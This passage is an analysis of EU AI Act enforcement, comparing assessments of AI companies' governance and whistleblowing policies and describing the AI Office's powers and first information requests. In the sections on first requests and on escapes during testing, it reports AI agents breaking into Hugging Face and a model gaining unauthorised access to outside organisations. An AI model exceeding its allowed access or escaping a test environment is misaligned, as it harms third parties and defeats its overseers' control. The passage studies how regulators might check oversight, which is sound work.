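The Governance and Accountability domain has four indicators: the company's structure and mandate, the transparency of its whistleblowing policy, the quality of that policy, and its reporting culture and track record on whistleblowing. Because three of the four are about whistleblowing, the grade reflects how a company treats staff who object much more than it reflects the company's risk officers or auditors. Those fall under Risk Governance, one of four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain. The experts graded only whole domains, so Risk Governance has no separate grade.

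Anthropic received a B for Governance and Accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, although Z.ai had answered the survey.

The experts' recommendations are more useful than the grades for anyone interested in the Code. The experts recommend that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. They also want Google DeepMind to clarify who has the authority to decide, because outsiders can't tell which internal body could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

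The index also sometimes assesses whether a function operates as designed. It rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which the policy alone would not have revealed.

### Where the two assessments disagree

Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Company | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance and Accountability, Future of Life Institute | Safety Frameworks, Future of Life Institute |
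|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | B− |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | C |

The study and the index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank the other three companies in opposite orders. Part of this disagreement is noise, because only four percentage points separate xAI from Google DeepMind in the study. But the gap between those two is wide in the index, so noise can't explain all of it.

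Whistleblowing explains much of xAI's result. In the study, xAI earned 75% for its whistleblowing commitments, while OpenAI earned 25% because its safety policy did not promise to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI does make that promise, but in a separate document that the study didn't count. xAI's safety policy counted for much less in the index, which considers all public documents and the company's record as well. xAI also did not answer the index's survey, in which 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing.

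Google DeepMind is the reverse case. Stelling and colleagues marked it down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary" and for referring to governance bodies without identifying them. They note that other assessments also give credit for safety research and model cards, on which DeepMind has more to show. The two assessments largely agree about its oversight, since the index's experts recommend a risk officer, an audit and a clear decision-maker, all of which the study found missing. The index's C− is compatible with the study's 12% because the C− mostly covers things other than oversight.

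The index is also more recent than the study, which mostly covers policies from 2025. It covers evidence up to June 2026, by which time several companies had rewritten their policies.

The study is the better source on the Code's four responsibilities because it scores each function separately and explains the scores. The index is better for identifying companies whose conduct contradicts their policies. Neither can establish whether a risk officer's warning has ever changed a release, because that requires internal records, which the AI Office can demand.

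### The AI Office's powers

Four articles of the AI Act contain the main powers:

- Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documents that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply.
- Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, either because the information it received was insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this.
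- Article 93 allows it to request measures. These include mitigating a risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
- Article 101 allows it to fine providers that break the rules, ignore a request, refuse access to a model or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Article 91, which lets the AI Office request documents and information, matters most for internal oversight because testing a model shows what it can do, but not who approved it or who objected. The rule against misleading information also gives the AI Office some leverage where the Code is vague. If Larkfield told the AI Office that its risk officer had no product duties when she did, the company could be fined for the false answer, even if the Code would have allowed the arrangement.

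None of the four articles seems to let the AI Office search a company's offices or compel staff to give interviews. This is a handicap in assessing whether a function operates as designed, because internal auditors learn much of what they know from talking to people. The AI Office can ask written questions, but a company's lawyers will usually draft the answers.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed procedure. Access to a model can include its source code and weights, and can go beyond what any employee has. The provider can be required to switch off logging that would show what the Commission's evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings. A provider that receives preliminary findings has at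 least 21 days to respond in writing.

Before it appoints an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. This safeguard is sensible but could rule out some of the best-qualified evaluators. METR, for example, signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, which would count against appointing it to evaluate an OpenAI model.

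### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, discusses the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the regulator very cooperative before August, but writes that the requests show it now expects companies to have prepared.

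Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

- how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

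The Commission did not send its requests on safety to every provider, because it had already been talking closely to some of them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can be fined if it ignores that too.

OpenAI and Anthropic then attracted special attention. In the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, a Commission spokesman said providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

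The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. As of 6 December, it said it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

No request is publicly known to have covered boards, risk officers or internal audit. The question about safety recommendations from outside comes closest, since a good answer would have to explain who reads them and who decides how to respond. The requests are not public, and the additional questions on Article 55 may have covered governance. But when Virkkunen described the topics again in October, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, and did not mention governance.

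It is understandable that a regulator with a few weeks' experience and two break-ins to investigate will ask about security measures first. But the break-ins also raise governance questions, such as who decided that the test environments were secure enough.

### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two incidents as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they are outside the AI Office's authority, but Bloomberg's sources said they could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

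The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception looks like a weak basis for a case. Although an attack on another company's servers has real-world effects, the Act's definition of such testing implies a planned trial, and nobody planned this attack.

Article 55 is a stronger argument for applying the Act before a model's release, because the risks it covers include those that stem from developing a model. If everything before release were exempt, the reference to development would lose most of its meaning. The companies can reply that the reference would still cover work on a model that is already on the market, such as further training. Whether the Act applies could therefore depend on whether the models involved were on the EU market at the time.

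The AI Office can largely avoid this dispute by asking about governance. A provider with one systemic-risk model on the EU market already has duties under Article 55, and the AI Office can ask who in the company carries them out, whatever the legal status of a particular test. The same people are probably responsible for released and unreleased models, so even if the AI Office loses the argument about the break-ins, it can still examine the oversight that failed to prevent them, as long as it ties its questions to the models on the market.

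### Thirty-six people

The unit that uses the new powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández had earlier counted 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff as working on AI safety. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but both are small compared with the companies' workforces.

A rough calculation suggests that this is enough for some work on governance. At the rate used for Larkfield's auditors, 36 people have about 7,900 working days a year. Gomez and colleagues allow 80 days for an internal audit of incident response. If each review took that long and the staff spent a quarter of their time on governance, they could complete about 25 reviews a year, more than one for each of 15 providers. But they also have to read every Model Report and follow up serious incidents, and a single contested investigation could occupy much of the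 unit for months.

Outside experts can help assess oversight functions. The European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk by a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that such an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate models and request measures. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

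The panel's expertise is mainly technical. Judging whether a risk committee does its job is closer to what bank supervisors do, so the AI Office could probably learn more about it from a few former supervisors than from a dozen more machine-learning researchers.

### What a request about Commitment 8 could ask for

A request about Commitment 8, on responsibilities, resources and risk culture, could follow the same four questions.

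| Question | What the AI Office could request | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the function exist? | Names and job descriptions for all four responsibilities, with each person's other duties | The risk officer also runs research |
| Is it well designed? | The risk committee's charter; the risk officer's terms of appointment and bonus; requests for staff and computing power, with the replies | The executive who wants the release also sets her pay and budget |
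| Does it operate as designed? | For two releases that the AI Office picks, the test results, the risk officer's opinion, the approvals and the committee's minutes; overdue audit findings; staff surveys by team | Opinions dated after the release; minutes that record no questions |
| Does it change outcomes? | Every release in the past two years that somebody objected to, and what happened next | No objections at all, or objections that never had any effect |

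The AI Office should pick the releases itself, because a company would offer its best ones. It should also ask for the original records rather than a summary written for the review. Sending the same request to every signatory would make the answers much easier to judge, because a risk committee that meets four times a year might seem negligent or normal depending on what the other companies do. Smaller companies that use the Code's lighter version should get a shorter request.

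Incidents are the best chance to see whether oversight changes anything. In the Hugging Face case, the AI Office could ask whether anyone at OpenAI had raised doubts about the test environment before July, whom they told, and when the directors of OpenAI Ireland found out. The answers would help show what the company needs to fix. If an engineer had warned her manager in May and the warning went no further, the fault would lie in the reporting lines. If nobody had noticed anything, the problem would more likely be a lack of expertise.

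Directors may stop recording their doubts if they know that a regulator reads the minutes, and raise them in private instead. Bank supervisors face the same problem and still ask for minutes. The AI Office could reduce it by treating recorded disagreement as a sign that oversight is working, and by being suspicious only of companies whose minutes show no disagreement.
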